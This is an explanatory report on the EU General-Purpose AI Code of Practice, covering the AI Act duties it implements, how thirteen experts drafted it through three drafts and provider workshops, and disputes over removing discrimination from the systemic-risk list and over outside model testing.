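# The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice: how it was drafted and which developers signed

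## What the code is and what a signature does

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary text describing how developers of general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build them into many products. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about 1,000 participants. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission's AI Office, which organised the drafting, now enforces the rules on these models.

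Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties behind it come from the AI Act and bind every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. Signing affects how a developer shows that it has obeyed the law and how closely the AI Office questions it, but not what the law requires.

### What the AI Act asks of developers

Article 53 applies to every developer of a general-purpose model (the AI Act says "provider"). The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, contains four main duties:

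- Draw up technical documentation of the model, covering its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities if they ask.
- Give information to companies that want to build the model into their own products, so that they understand what it can and cannot do.
- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for finding and respecting the notices by which rightsholders opt out of data mining.
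- Publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training.

Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its architecture and information on its use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and pass on the model. They still need the copyright policy and the public summary. As a rough test, Commission guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate text, audio, images or video, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

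Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's online edition of the law, on its *Article 55* page, broadly covers large-scale risk from the most capable models, meaning harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread widely through the products built on them. Because nobody can measure this risk directly before a model is in use, the AI Act uses training compute as a proxy. It presumes that a model has the relevant "high-impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the lower figure. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold.

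Developers must notify the Commission of these models and evaluate each one with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. The open-source exemption does not apply to these models.

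### Why the detail sits in a code

Both articles leave companies unsure exactly how to comply. For example, they don't specify how much detail is "sufficiently detailed" or how many days count as an undue delay. Article 56 leaves such questions to codes of practice, which the AI Office must "encourage and facilitate". These codes are to settle, among other things, how developers keep their documentation up to date, which systemic risks they must look for, and how they should assess and manage those risks in proportion to their severity and probability.

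The AI Act's preamble briefly explains this arrangement. According to the European Commission's *Recital 116* page, codes should "reflect the state of the art" and take account of a diverse set of perspectives. The code can also be revised faster than the law. The AI Office plans to review it at least every two years, and it can be changed without Parliament and the member states reopening the law.

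Article 56 also gives developers and other groups different roles in drafting a code. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 56 Codes of Practice* lets the AI Office invite all developers "to participate in the drawing-up", while civil society organisations, academics and others "may support the process". The article says a code should take due account of the interests of everyone concerned, including people affected by the models, but it leaves plenty of room to argue about how much weight each group should get.

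If no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write its own common rules and make them binding. Developers who disliked the drafts had to weigh them against that possibility.

Under the AI Act, the code is meant to fill the gap until there are harmonised standards, which are technical specifications from Europe's standards bodies. Authorities will presume that a company following one of these standards complies with the duties it covers. Following the code does not give a company this "presumption of conformity".

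### The three chapters

The code's three chapters contain twelve commitments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models and correspond to Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the small number of developers whose models carry systemic risk, though others may sign it.

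The Transparency chapter consists largely of a form. Developers that sign the code fill it in for each model and keep each version's documentation for ten years, according to an outline by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The AI Office can request all of this documentation. Companies that build on the model get a shorter version, which leaves out details such as the computing resources and energy used in training. If they need more information to integrate the model, the signatory has 14 days to answer. Signatories don't have to publish any of this, but they do have to publish a summary of training content, which follows a separate Commission template.

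The Copyright chapter adds some practical detail to the required copyright policy. Signatories' web crawlers, the programs that collect text and images from websites, must respect machine-readable opt-outs, must not bypass technical barriers such as paywalls, and must avoid sites that courts or public authorities have recognised as persistently infringing copyright. Signatories also take measures against outputs that reproduce protected works and name a contact for complaints from rightsholders.

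The Safety and Security chapter requires more. A signatory writes a framework that explains when it will test its models and how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. Before putting a model on the market, it identifies and analyses the systemic risks, such as help with making chemical or biological weapons, and adds safeguards until it judges the remaining risk acceptable by its own stated criteria. It then sends the AI Office a confidential report justifying that conclusion. The incident rules are the clearest example of what the code adds to the law. Article 55 requires reporting "without undue delay", and the chapter sets specific deadlines: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights.

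### What a signature changes

To sign the code, somebody with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, signs a form and emails it to the AI Office. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on signing, there is no deadline, although the Commission asked existing developers to sign before 1 August 2025, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. If the code changes, signatories are invited to sign the new version. A developer may leave out a chapter, but it then loses the benefits of signing for the duties that chapter covers.

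A developer that has signed the code can use it to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55. However, the code's text, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", so the Commission could in principle find that a signatory had kept every commitment and still broken the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, likewise describes the legal effect of such codes as "limited" in its preamble. It also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal legal act and give it "general validity within the Union", a power the Commission had never used on this code.

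Signing makes a company's dealings with the regulator more predictable. The Commission says it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the code, so the AI Office can check a known list of commitments instead of working out from scratch how each company has interpreted the law.

Signatories also got an easier first year. If they did not implement every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith and help them catch up. Two European Commission pages differ on how firm this promise was. The questions and answers on the final code say that the AI Office "will not consider" such signatories to have broken their commitments and will not reproach them for violating the AI Act. The questions and answers on signing say "will not necessarily consider". According to the first page, the arrangement ends on 2 August 2026.

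A developer that does not sign the code has the same legal duties but must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets them. It must report its measures to the AI Office, and the Commission expects it to explain why they are enough, for example through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the code.

A company that doesn't sign may also face more requests for information and for access to its models so that the AI Office can test them, for as long as the models exist. The Commission's reason is that it knows less about how non-signatories comply. That is reasonable, though a company could understandably see the extra requests as a penalty.

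### Fines

The Commission's questions and answers do not promise signatories lower fines. The page on signing does not mention fines, and the page on the final code says only that the Commission will enforce all the obligations with fines from 2 August 2026.

Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for a developer is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The 3% limit applies to developers with turnover above €500 million, so one with €10 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €300 million. In setting the amount, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as commitments the developer made in a code of practice.

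Article 101 does not say whether those commitments raise or lower a fine. According to the law firm comparison in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), adherence "may be a mitigating factor in fines". This seems the natural interpretation for a company that has made an honest effort to keep its commitments. It is less obvious that a signature would help a company that signed the code and then ignored it. Signing does not give either company immunity.

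Signing also affects a developer's exposure to fines indirectly. The Commission can fine a developer for ignoring a request for information, answering it misleadingly, or refusing access to a model. Non-signatories can expect more such requests, so they will have more chances to mishandle one.

### The dates

The AI Act called for a finished code by 2 May 2025, but the code came out about ten weeks late, on 10 July. It then needed official approval before signatories could rely on it. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, gave that approval on 1 August by assessing the code as adequate. The duties in Articles 53 and 55 began to apply the next day.

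The AI Office had no power to enforce these rules for a year, until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, require a developer to reduce a risk, impose fines and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn from the market, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The July 2026 amendment postponed other parts of the AI Act but did not change this date. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

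### Fair procedure and the decision to sign

When the code came out, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, urged developers to sign it, arguing that it was "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and so in line with their needs (IAPP, *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*).

That sentence contains two ideas. One is that developers will like the content because they helped shape it. The other is the old idea, called procedural legitimacy, that people and firms accept a rule more readily when they had a fair say in making it, even if they would have preferred a different rule. For that reason, a litigant who loses after a full and fair hearing may accept the judgment while still thinking it wrong.

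The idea is hard to test with most laws, because everyone has to obey them and an outsider can't easily tell willing acceptance from fear of a fine. The code seems to offer a better test. Its underlying duties bind all developers, but signing is optional, and the Commission publishes the names of those that sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, plus xAI, a partial signatory that accepted one chapter. Meta is not on the list. We can therefore compare the developers that took part in the drafting with those that signed.

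Even if the developers that took part in the drafting were also the ones that signed, taking part may not be why they signed. Signing makes dealing with the regulator easier, so a company might sign even if it thought the drafting was unfair. Developers also chose whether to take part, and those already inclined to cooperate with the EU may have been the most likely to do both.

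## How the text was drafted, July 2024 to July 2025

Participation in the drafting ranged from filling in an online survey to sitting in a closed meeting with the people who wrote the text. Article 56 of the AI Act, which MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* reproduces in full, gives developers and other groups different roles but otherwise sets few rules for how to draft a code. It does not require a public consultation, a comment period or a second draft.

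The AI Office chose to have independent experts write the text, a plenary of interested parties comment on each draft, and developers attend separate workshops. It announced this plan on 30 July 2024 in its *Call for Expression of Interest*.

### The call for participants

Applicants had a little under four weeks to apply, until 25 August 2024. Those admitted would join the plenary and could choose one or more of its four working groups. All meetings would be online, and all participants, including the experts who wrote the text, would be unpaid.

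The conditions for taking part depended on the type of applicant. Developers had to show that they already offered a general-purpose model in the EU or had taken genuine steps to do so. Companies that build on other firms' models, and trade associations, needed existing or planned operations in the EU and a legitimate interest in the code. Charities and rightsholders' organisations had to be present in the EU and represent a wider group, so the AI Office advised individual rightsholders to work through an association. Academics and other independent experts could live anywhere but had to prove their expertise, and they took part as individuals. Every organisation also had to be in the EU's Transparency Register, a public list of groups that seek to influence EU policy.

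Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals had applied by early September, according to the European Commission's *AI Office received strong interest* (2024). Nearly 400 of those approved were organisations, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. On publication day, the Commission gave a total of over 1,000 stakeholders, but its questions and answers give more than 1,400 participants, including the member states' representatives.

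Alongside the call, the AI Office ran a consultation open to everyone, whether or not they applied to join the plenary. It closed on 18 September with 427 submissions, which the experts drew on to write the first draft.

### The thirteen chairs

The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs from academics and independent experts who had volunteered. Candidates needed expertise in the subject of at least one working group, and had to be able to manage a large discussion and condense many comments. They could not have any financial or other interest that could affect their impartiality, and they had to declare any interests related to the code. The AI Office also aimed for gender and geographic balance.

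It appointed five chairs and eight vice-chairs. The first working group had separate chairs for transparency and copyright. The backgrounds below come from the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and are as of the experts' appointment.

| Working group | Expert | Background |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, co-chair (transparency) | Director of the ELLIS Alicante Foundation; AI researcher |
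| | Alexander Peukert, co-chair (copyright) | Law professor at Goethe University Frankfurt; copyright specialist |
| | Rishi Bommasani, vice-chair (transparency) | Researcher at Stanford on the social impact of general-purpose models |
| | Céline Castets-Renard, vice-chair (copyright) | Law professor at the University of Ottawa |
| 2. Risk identification and assessment | Matthias Samwald, chair | Associate professor of AI at the Medical University of Vienna |
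| | Marta Ziosi, vice-chair | Researcher at Oxford on standards for advanced AI |
| | Alexander Zacherl, vice-chair | Independent systems designer; helped build the UK AI Safety Institute's technical team |
| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio, chair | Professor at the Université de Montréal; Turing Award winner for work on deep learning |
| | Daniel Privitera, vice-chair | Head of the KIRA Center, an AI policy non-profit in Berlin |
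| | Nitarshan Rajkumar, vice-chair | Doctoral researcher at Cambridge; former UK government adviser |
| 4. Internal risk management and governance | Marietje Schaake, chair | Fellow at Stanford; member of the European Parliament from 2009 to 2019 |
| | Markus Anderljung, vice-chair | Researcher on AI regulation; adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security |
| | Anka Reuel, vice-chair | Doctoral researcher in computer science at Stanford |

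Ten of the 13 came from EU countries. Bommasani is American, and Bengio and Rajkumar are Canadian. Zacherl had worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The call ruled out conflicting interests but did not bar people who had once worked for a developer.

### Who wrote, who commented and who approved

The chairs and vice-chairs (together "the chairs" from here on) drafted the text. Their task was to turn the submissions into a draft, collect reactions and redraft. The cover of the final Transparency chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists Oliver and Bommasani as the chapter's two authors.

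They worked closely with the AI Office, which organised the meetings and had hired a consortium of Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies to help. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consortium prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting.

Everyone else, including the developers, could only comment. Under the call, participants were asked to look for common ground, but the plenary had no vote on the text. Member states followed the work through the AI Board, whose members met the chairs between drafts. Public bodies from around the world that work on AI risk could attend as observers.

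The AI Office and the AI Board could accept or reject the finished text, and had to publish an assessment of whether it adequately covered the law. Developers also had influence, because a voluntary code would be of little use if none of them signed it. The call provided for a closing plenary where they could say whether they expected to use it.

### Three ways of being heard

Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary, which was held online on 30 September 2024. After that, participants could reach the chairs in working-group meetings and in writing, and developers could also reach them in the provider workshops.

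**Working-group meetings.** Each group had about 300 members, according to MediaLaws. Only ten pre-selected participants could speak at each meeting. The others answered the chairs' questions in online polls and submitted their own through Slido, a web tool where participants vote for the questions they want answered. Attendees told Corporate Europe Observatory that the organisers normally took the ten questions with the most votes. Participants without a speaking slot could not unmute themselves, and there was no chat, but they could react to speakers with emojis. Participants sometimes had to apply for a slot before they had seen the draft under discussion.

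After each draft, participants could submit written comments through a survey. This was the most detailed way for the whole plenary to give feedback, and participants had two weeks to reply under the terms of the call. For the first draft, each organisation could submit only one reply, however many representatives it had in the working groups. The AI Office kept the replies confidential.

**Provider workshops.** Developers met the chairs without the rest of the plenary. The first workshop was set for 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out. According to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the chairs would lead the discussion with guiding questions, some based on the developers' consultation responses. One part would cover systemic risk and the other transparency and copyright. The Chatham House rule would apply, so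 participants could repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

To qualify for these workshops, a company had to declare in its application that it met the AI Act's definition of a provider, and supply evidence. Corporate Europe Observatory reported a list of just over thirty invited organisations. Fifteen were American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the European companies included France's Mistral AI. An invitation doesn't show whether a company attended or how much it contributed.

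In the call, the AI Office promised to tell the plenary what happened in these meetings, for example by "drawing-up meeting minutes" and giving them to all plenary participants. Before the first workshop, it promised all participants minutes, though only "high-level" ones. In December the Commission wrote that minutes had been taken and "will be shared". Participants later disputed that they had received them, and this became part of the complaint about privileged access.

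Late in the process, with the third draft, the chairs announced plans to add workshops with civil society organisations and with companies that build on general-purpose models. In its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), the European consumer organisation BEUC thanked the chairs for a civil society workshop.

### The three drafts

The table shows how long participants had to respond in writing and how many submissions arrived. The counts come from the chairs' opening statement in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

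| Round | Opened | Closed | Days | Written submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening consultation | 30 July 2024 | 18 September 2024 | 50 | 427 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 | 336 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 | No separate figure |

In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs, who had started only in October, called the draft "light in detail" and said they had not had enough time to work out detailed proposals. It contained 22 measures, many with open questions on which the chairs wanted advice. The working groups discussed the draft from 18 to 21 November, and the whole plenary met on 22 November.

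The chairs had three weeks after the comment period ended to finish the second draft. In that time they also presented their work to the AI Board and members of the European Parliament. The second draft added detail and reorganised the text into objectives, commitments and measures. It also gave preliminary examples of key performance indicators, which are measurable signs that a developer is keeping a commitment.

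Participants had almost four weeks to comment on this draft, but the period included Christmas and New Year. The timetable in the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) put two of the five working-group meetings, on governance and copyright, after the deadline for written comments. Members of those groups had to write their comments before hearing the chairs discuss the draft. The provider workshops were due the following week.

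The third draft was planned for the week of 17 February 2025 but came out on 11 March. It had 18 commitments, two for all developers and 16 for those whose models carry systemic risk. The chairs dropped the performance indicators and told readers not to expect them in the final code. They also added the documentation form that became the core of the Transparency chapter. The working groups were to meet in the week of 17 March. Developers were to meet a week later for the fourth provider workshops, according to the timetable in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A last plenary to sum up the round was planned for 28 March, two days before written comments closed.

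The number of comments on the third draft has to be estimated from the European Commission's total of more than 1,600 written submissions over the whole process. The third draft received at least 480 or so if that total includes the opening consultation, and more than 900 if it doesn't. The AI Office supported the higher figure in its farewell message to participants, reproduced in CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by attributing the 1,600 responses to the "three drafting iterations". The lower figure still seems more likely, because it is closer to the numbers for the first two drafts, but either would make this the busiest of the three comment rounds.

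### One round from two sides

Suppose a small child-protection charity and a large developer both wanted to change the first draft. The examples are invented, but the steps follow the November 2024 procedure.

The charity has one policy officer, who also works on several other laws. She wants the code to treat AI-generated images of child sexual abuse as a systemic risk. The draft comes out on a Thursday, and the working group on risk assessment meets the following week. She applies to speak but doesn't get one of the ten slots, which are open to about 300 members, so she posts a question on Slido. It will probably be answered only if enough other participants vote for it, and she has little chance to ask for votes because the meeting has no chat.

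That leaves the survey, which is due by noon on 28 November. The European AI Office's form, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), has a four-step scale for rating each measure, from "should be removed in its entirety" to "close to where it needs to be". She can then explain the rating, suggest improvements and propose a performance indicator. In the sections on systemic risk, each answer is limited to 500 characters, or about 80 words. One question is about how the list of risks should deal with this kind of material. She answers it, skips most of the other measures and uploads a longer position paper at the end.

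The developer, by contrast, worries that documenting the energy used to train a model will be expensive and imprecise. It has staff in all four working groups, but it too can send only one reply. Answers on transparency measures are limited to 2,000 characters each. The form also has questions just for developers, such as which items of documentation would be most expensive to provide and which they would prefer not to make public. The developer ticks energy consumption. Its trade association, also a participant, makes the same point in a separate reply.

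The developer can also raise the matter in a provider workshop, where the chairs can ask why the figure is hard to produce and what the company could provide instead. The charity has no such meeting in this round, so if the chairs misunderstand its 80 words, it may not find out until the next draft.

Both comments go to the chairs, along with more than 350 other submissions. The call does not provide for individual replies, so when the second draft comes out on 19 December, the charity and the developer check whether it reflects their comments. If it doesn't, they can comment again by 15 January. The chairs later drop all performance indicators, including the one the charity proposed.

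### The missed deadline and the last meetings

The AI Office originally planned to finish the code in April 2025. When the first draft came out, the Commission expected the final text in May, and it still expected this in March. The legal deadline of 2 May passed without a code. In early June, Euronews (2025) reported that the code was now due before August.

MediaLaws attributes the delay to the many comments and criticisms that the third draft attracted, and reports that developers were consulted before the final version appeared. Kroet's *EU Commission to stage workshop* reports that the US government's Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter in April objecting to the code. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM asked for a text that was "as simple as possible". These events fit the timing of the delay, but they don't show how much of it each caused. The AI Office was also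 busy in April and May with a separate consultation on guidelines about which models and companies the rules cover.

The plenary's last chance to comment in writing on a draft was at the end of March 2025, 102 days before the final text came out.

The process ended with an AI Board meeting on 30 June, a provider workshop on 2 July and a joint closing event on 3 July, according to *GPAI launch 2 August 2025*, a set of slides by Frank (2025), a lawyer at Taylor Wessing. The workshop appears to be the one that Kroet had described a few days earlier from an internal Commission document. Its agenda included the final code and the "benefits of signing the Code", so by this stage the AI Office was trying to win signatures as well as finish the text.

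The closing event covered the main feedback and what had changed in response. According to Frank, the Transparency chapter no longer required developers to complete the documentation form if they recorded the information suitably elsewhere. A developer unable to estimate the energy used in training could say so and explain what information was missing. The slides do not identify who asked for the change.

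On 10 July the Commission announced that it had "received" the final code from the 13 experts, and published it the same day. By then the AI Office had held 18 working-group meetings and plenaries.

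## Two disputed safety provisions: illegal discrimination and outside testing

The AI Office kept participants' written comments confidential, so nobody outside the process can count how many participants asked for a particular change. Outsiders can still compare the drafts with one another, with the requests that later became public, and with the chairs' notes explaining their changes to the second and third drafts.

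Google and Microsoft wanted large-scale illegal discrimination taken off the Safety and Security chapter's list of risks that every signatory must assess, and the chairs removed it in March 2025. Developers also objected to the chapter's strict requirements for testing by outside evaluators, but the chairs broadened them in the third draft and kept a version in the final text.

### How discrimination came off the list

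Every signatory to the chapter must assess each risk on the code's main list of systemic risks for every model the chapter covers. For other risks, much more depends on the developer's own judgement.

The first draft had six risks on this list: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over autonomous models; the use of models to automate AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale illegal discrimination. Signatories could add others, such as major accidents or large-scale invasions of privacy. The chairs also asked participants which risks to add, so they seem to have expected the list to grow.

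The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, wanted a broader entry on discrimination. In its comments on the draft, CDT (2024) argued that the qualifier "large-scale" could lead developers to neglect discrimination against small minorities, who most need protection. It also considered "illegal" too narrow, partly because it is unclear how anti-discrimination law applies to this technology. The chairs kept both qualifiers.

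In their *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs merged the risk of automated AI research into that of losing human oversight, leaving five "selected" risks. They described discrimination in more detail and gave two examples: the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions, and models that pass discriminatory patterns on to many products. They excluded intentional misuse.

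The second draft also had a separate list of "additional risks for consideration", including invasions of privacy and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It was a little firmer than the first draft, since signatories now had to consider these risks. But the list also gave the chairs somewhere to move a risk without deleting it, and they moved discrimination there in the third draft.

| Version | Position of discrimination | Operative words |
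|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | One of six risks that signatories must treat as systemic | "Large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities, or societies" |
| Second draft, December 2024 | One of five such risks | "Risks from model propensities causing large-scale illegal discrimination" |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Not among the four remaining risks; an example on a separate list "for potential consideration" | "risk to non-discrimination" |
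| Final text, July 2025 | Not among the four specified risks; covered by a general duty to consider risks to fundamental rights | "compiling a list of risks that could stem from the model" |

Under the third draft, a signatory had to assess a risk from the separate list only if the risk was both reasonably foreseeable for the model and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model.

The four remaining risks also came with stricter duties. For each, a signatory had to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one it considered unacceptable, and try to measure how close its model was to each level. For any other risk it chose to assess, the signatory still needed criteria for what was acceptable, but defining levels was optional.

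Suppose employers across Europe screen job applicants with products built on the same model, and the model gives lower scores to people with foreign-sounding names. The second draft would have required the developer to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk and define an unacceptable level of it. The third draft would have allowed the developer to first consider whether the problem was specific to the most advanced models. If older and weaker models had the same bias, the developer could conclude that it wasn't and stop assessing it under the code.

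### The Google and Microsoft papers, and the objections

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group that also campaigns on lobbying, saw confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had submitted to EU member states. Both companies argued, in identical wording, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should be among the optional risks.

Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the two competitors had coordinated their positions in detail. That is plausible, although they may instead have taken the passage from a shared trade association or adviser. The papers went to governments, but the chairs could have heard the same arguments from the AI Board or in the provider workshops.

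Many civil society groups objected to the third draft. In an open letter to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen, several criticised the chairs for making measures against fundamental rights abuses, child sexual abuse material and privacy violations voluntary. They also objected that companies building products on the models would have to assess these risks alone. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, eight current and former members of the European Parliament expressed "great concern" to Virkkunen about this loophole.

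Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom of expression group, objected to the foreseeability test because developers themselves would decide what was foreseeable. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which belonged to three of the working groups, warned that the requirements were moving "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act" (CAIDP). The human rights organisation WITNESS also wrote in *EU AI Act* (2025) that the changes undermined fundamental rights.

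Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, compared general-purpose models to car engines. Regulators set safety standards for an engine instead of certifying each type of car built with it. The comparison suits discrimination well because a developer can deal once with a bias that comes from its model, while the companies that use the model would each have to find it for themselves.

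### Why the chairs say they moved it

The chairs gave two reasons in the third draft. First, they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. Second, they thought some of the risks they had removed were serious but better handled by other laws. They named the AI Act's rules on AI systems (the finished products rather than the models inside them), the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

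The first reason has some support in the AI Act, which defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. On a strict reading, a harm that weaker models could cause just as easily is not a systemic risk, however many people it affects. Helping an amateur make a biological weapon meets this test more clearly than ranking job applicants unfairly. In the second draft, the chairs had already attributed discrimination to a model's "propensities", or tendencies, rather than its capabilities.

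A week later, CDT's detailed reply, *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), argued that this reading was too narrow. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, and its preamble gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples. The preamble also describes systemic risk as growing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. A bias that is tolerable in a little-used model can therefore become a systemic problem when thousands of products depend on the model.

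CDT also argued that discrimination could meet the chairs' test. It cited research on African-American English which found that larger models understood the dialect better but could also be more prejudiced against it. This is a counterexample to the idea that bias is unrelated to advanced capabilities, although evidence on one American dialect can't show how common the pattern is.

CDT was more persuasive on the second reason, because each of the other laws leaves gaps:

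- The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems don't cover every product built on a general-purpose model. Where they do apply, the company making the product has to reduce only the risks that it can reasonably address through the product's design or through technical information. It usually can't retrain the model.
- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU.
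- The Digital Markets Act applies to companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and it contains no duty to assess risks to fundamental rights.
- Under the General Data Protection Regulation, regulators were still working out case by case which models the law covers.

The legal argument does not explain why the chairs changed their minds when they did. They listed discrimination in November 2024 and removed it in March 2025, and the AI Act's definition did not change in between. They had already quoted that definition in the second draft.

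The chairs may simply have needed more time. They had written the second draft in three weeks, and warned in it that they might not yet have addressed passages they left unchanged. The AI Office was also reconsidering the list by then. It wrote in a note in the draft that systemic risk had to mean the same thing for all developers, including those that did not sign, so the list might ultimately belong in the Office's own guidelines.

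Another change in the third draft suggests that the chairs were checking their text more strictly against the law. The draft required signatories to publish their safety frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce risk, rather than in every case. The chairs said they made this change to align the code better with the AI Act, although they noted that publishing such documents was already common in the industry.

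However, the companies were making the same legal argument. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Google and Microsoft complained in their papers that the code's requirements "go beyond the scope of the AI Act". If that argument convinced the chairs, lobbying and the chairs' own reading of the law were both part of the explanation.

In their notes on other provisions, the chairs often mention who had asked for a change. For example, they wrote that they removed a regular check on whether a company had followed its own safety framework after "many stakeholders, in particular providers" complained about paperwork. They mention no request in the note on discrimination, although at least two developers had made one. The request may not have influenced them, or they may have preferred to give only the legal reason.

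Two large developers asked for the change and got it, though this sequence does not prove that their request caused it. Still, their pressure seems likely to have made some difference, especially since they were among the companies whose signatures the Commission most wanted and the chairs had kept discrimination on the list through two drafts.

### What the final text requires on fundamental rights

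The final text did not put discrimination back on the main list. The four risks that every signatory must assess are still cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the chairs strengthened the process for identifying other risks.

Under the final Safety and Security chapter, a signatory first lists the risks from its model that could be systemic, and it must base this list on several broad types of risk. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, notes that these types include risks to fundamental rights, among them the right not to suffer discrimination. The signatory then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic. It must also work out scenarios in which each systemic risk could cause harm.

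The signatory in the hiring example could still conclude that its model's bias was not a systemic risk. But it would have to consider fundamental rights when drawing up its list, whereas the third draft required it to take up such a risk only if it could reasonably foresee that the model would pose it. It would also have to take account of information about similar models, serious incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office or the AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts. If the AI Office published evidence that models of this kind discriminated against job applicants, the signatory would have to consider that evidence.

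This is weaker than the first two drafts but stronger than the third. It also goes partly against the wishes of Google and Microsoft, which had asked for the discrimination provision to be optional. Objections from civil society and members of parliament may have caused this partial reversal, but the evidence for that is no better than the evidence that lobbying caused the original change. In both cases, the evidence is a request followed by a revision, and the final chapter has no notes explaining what the chairs changed or why.

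The incident-reporting rules also became firmer on fundamental rights. In the second draft, the chairs asked signatories to focus on finding incidents that were "more feasible to identify". Their examples were deaths, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, and damage to property or the environment. They did not include violations of laws protecting fundamental rights, but the final text sets a deadline for reporting those too.

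### Outside testing from draft to draft

Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies to evaluate models with systemic risk, but it does not require anyone outside the company to take part. The Act's preamble mentions both internal and independent external testing, as appropriate. The chairs therefore had to decide when outsiders should be involved.

The argument for outside testing is that a company that does all its own testing decides how hard to look for problems, and it has a commercial interest in releasing its model on time. The main practical objection is that few organisations have the skills to test the most advanced models. Developers also worry about delays and about giving outsiders access to confidential information.

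| Version | Outside testing before release | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" | None stated, but the general commitment applied only "as appropriate" |
| Second draft | Required for some systemic risks | The developer can show that its model adds no risk beyond models already on the EU market and has enough expertise to assess the risk; or it can't find a qualified assessor |
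| Third draft | Required "for all systemic risks identified", from 2 November 2025 | The model is derived from, or at least as safe as, a suitable existing model; or the developer can't find a qualified assessor |
| Final text | Outside evaluation of the model in addition to the developer's own | The model is at least as safe as a suitable existing model; or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator |

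The first draft was broad but vague about outside testing. The chairs suggested that the AI Office or "appropriate third-party evaluators" could do it, but did not say how much would be sufficient. They asked participants when outside testing would be appropriate, when it would be unnecessary or even counterproductive, and who would count as a suitable evaluator in such a young industry.

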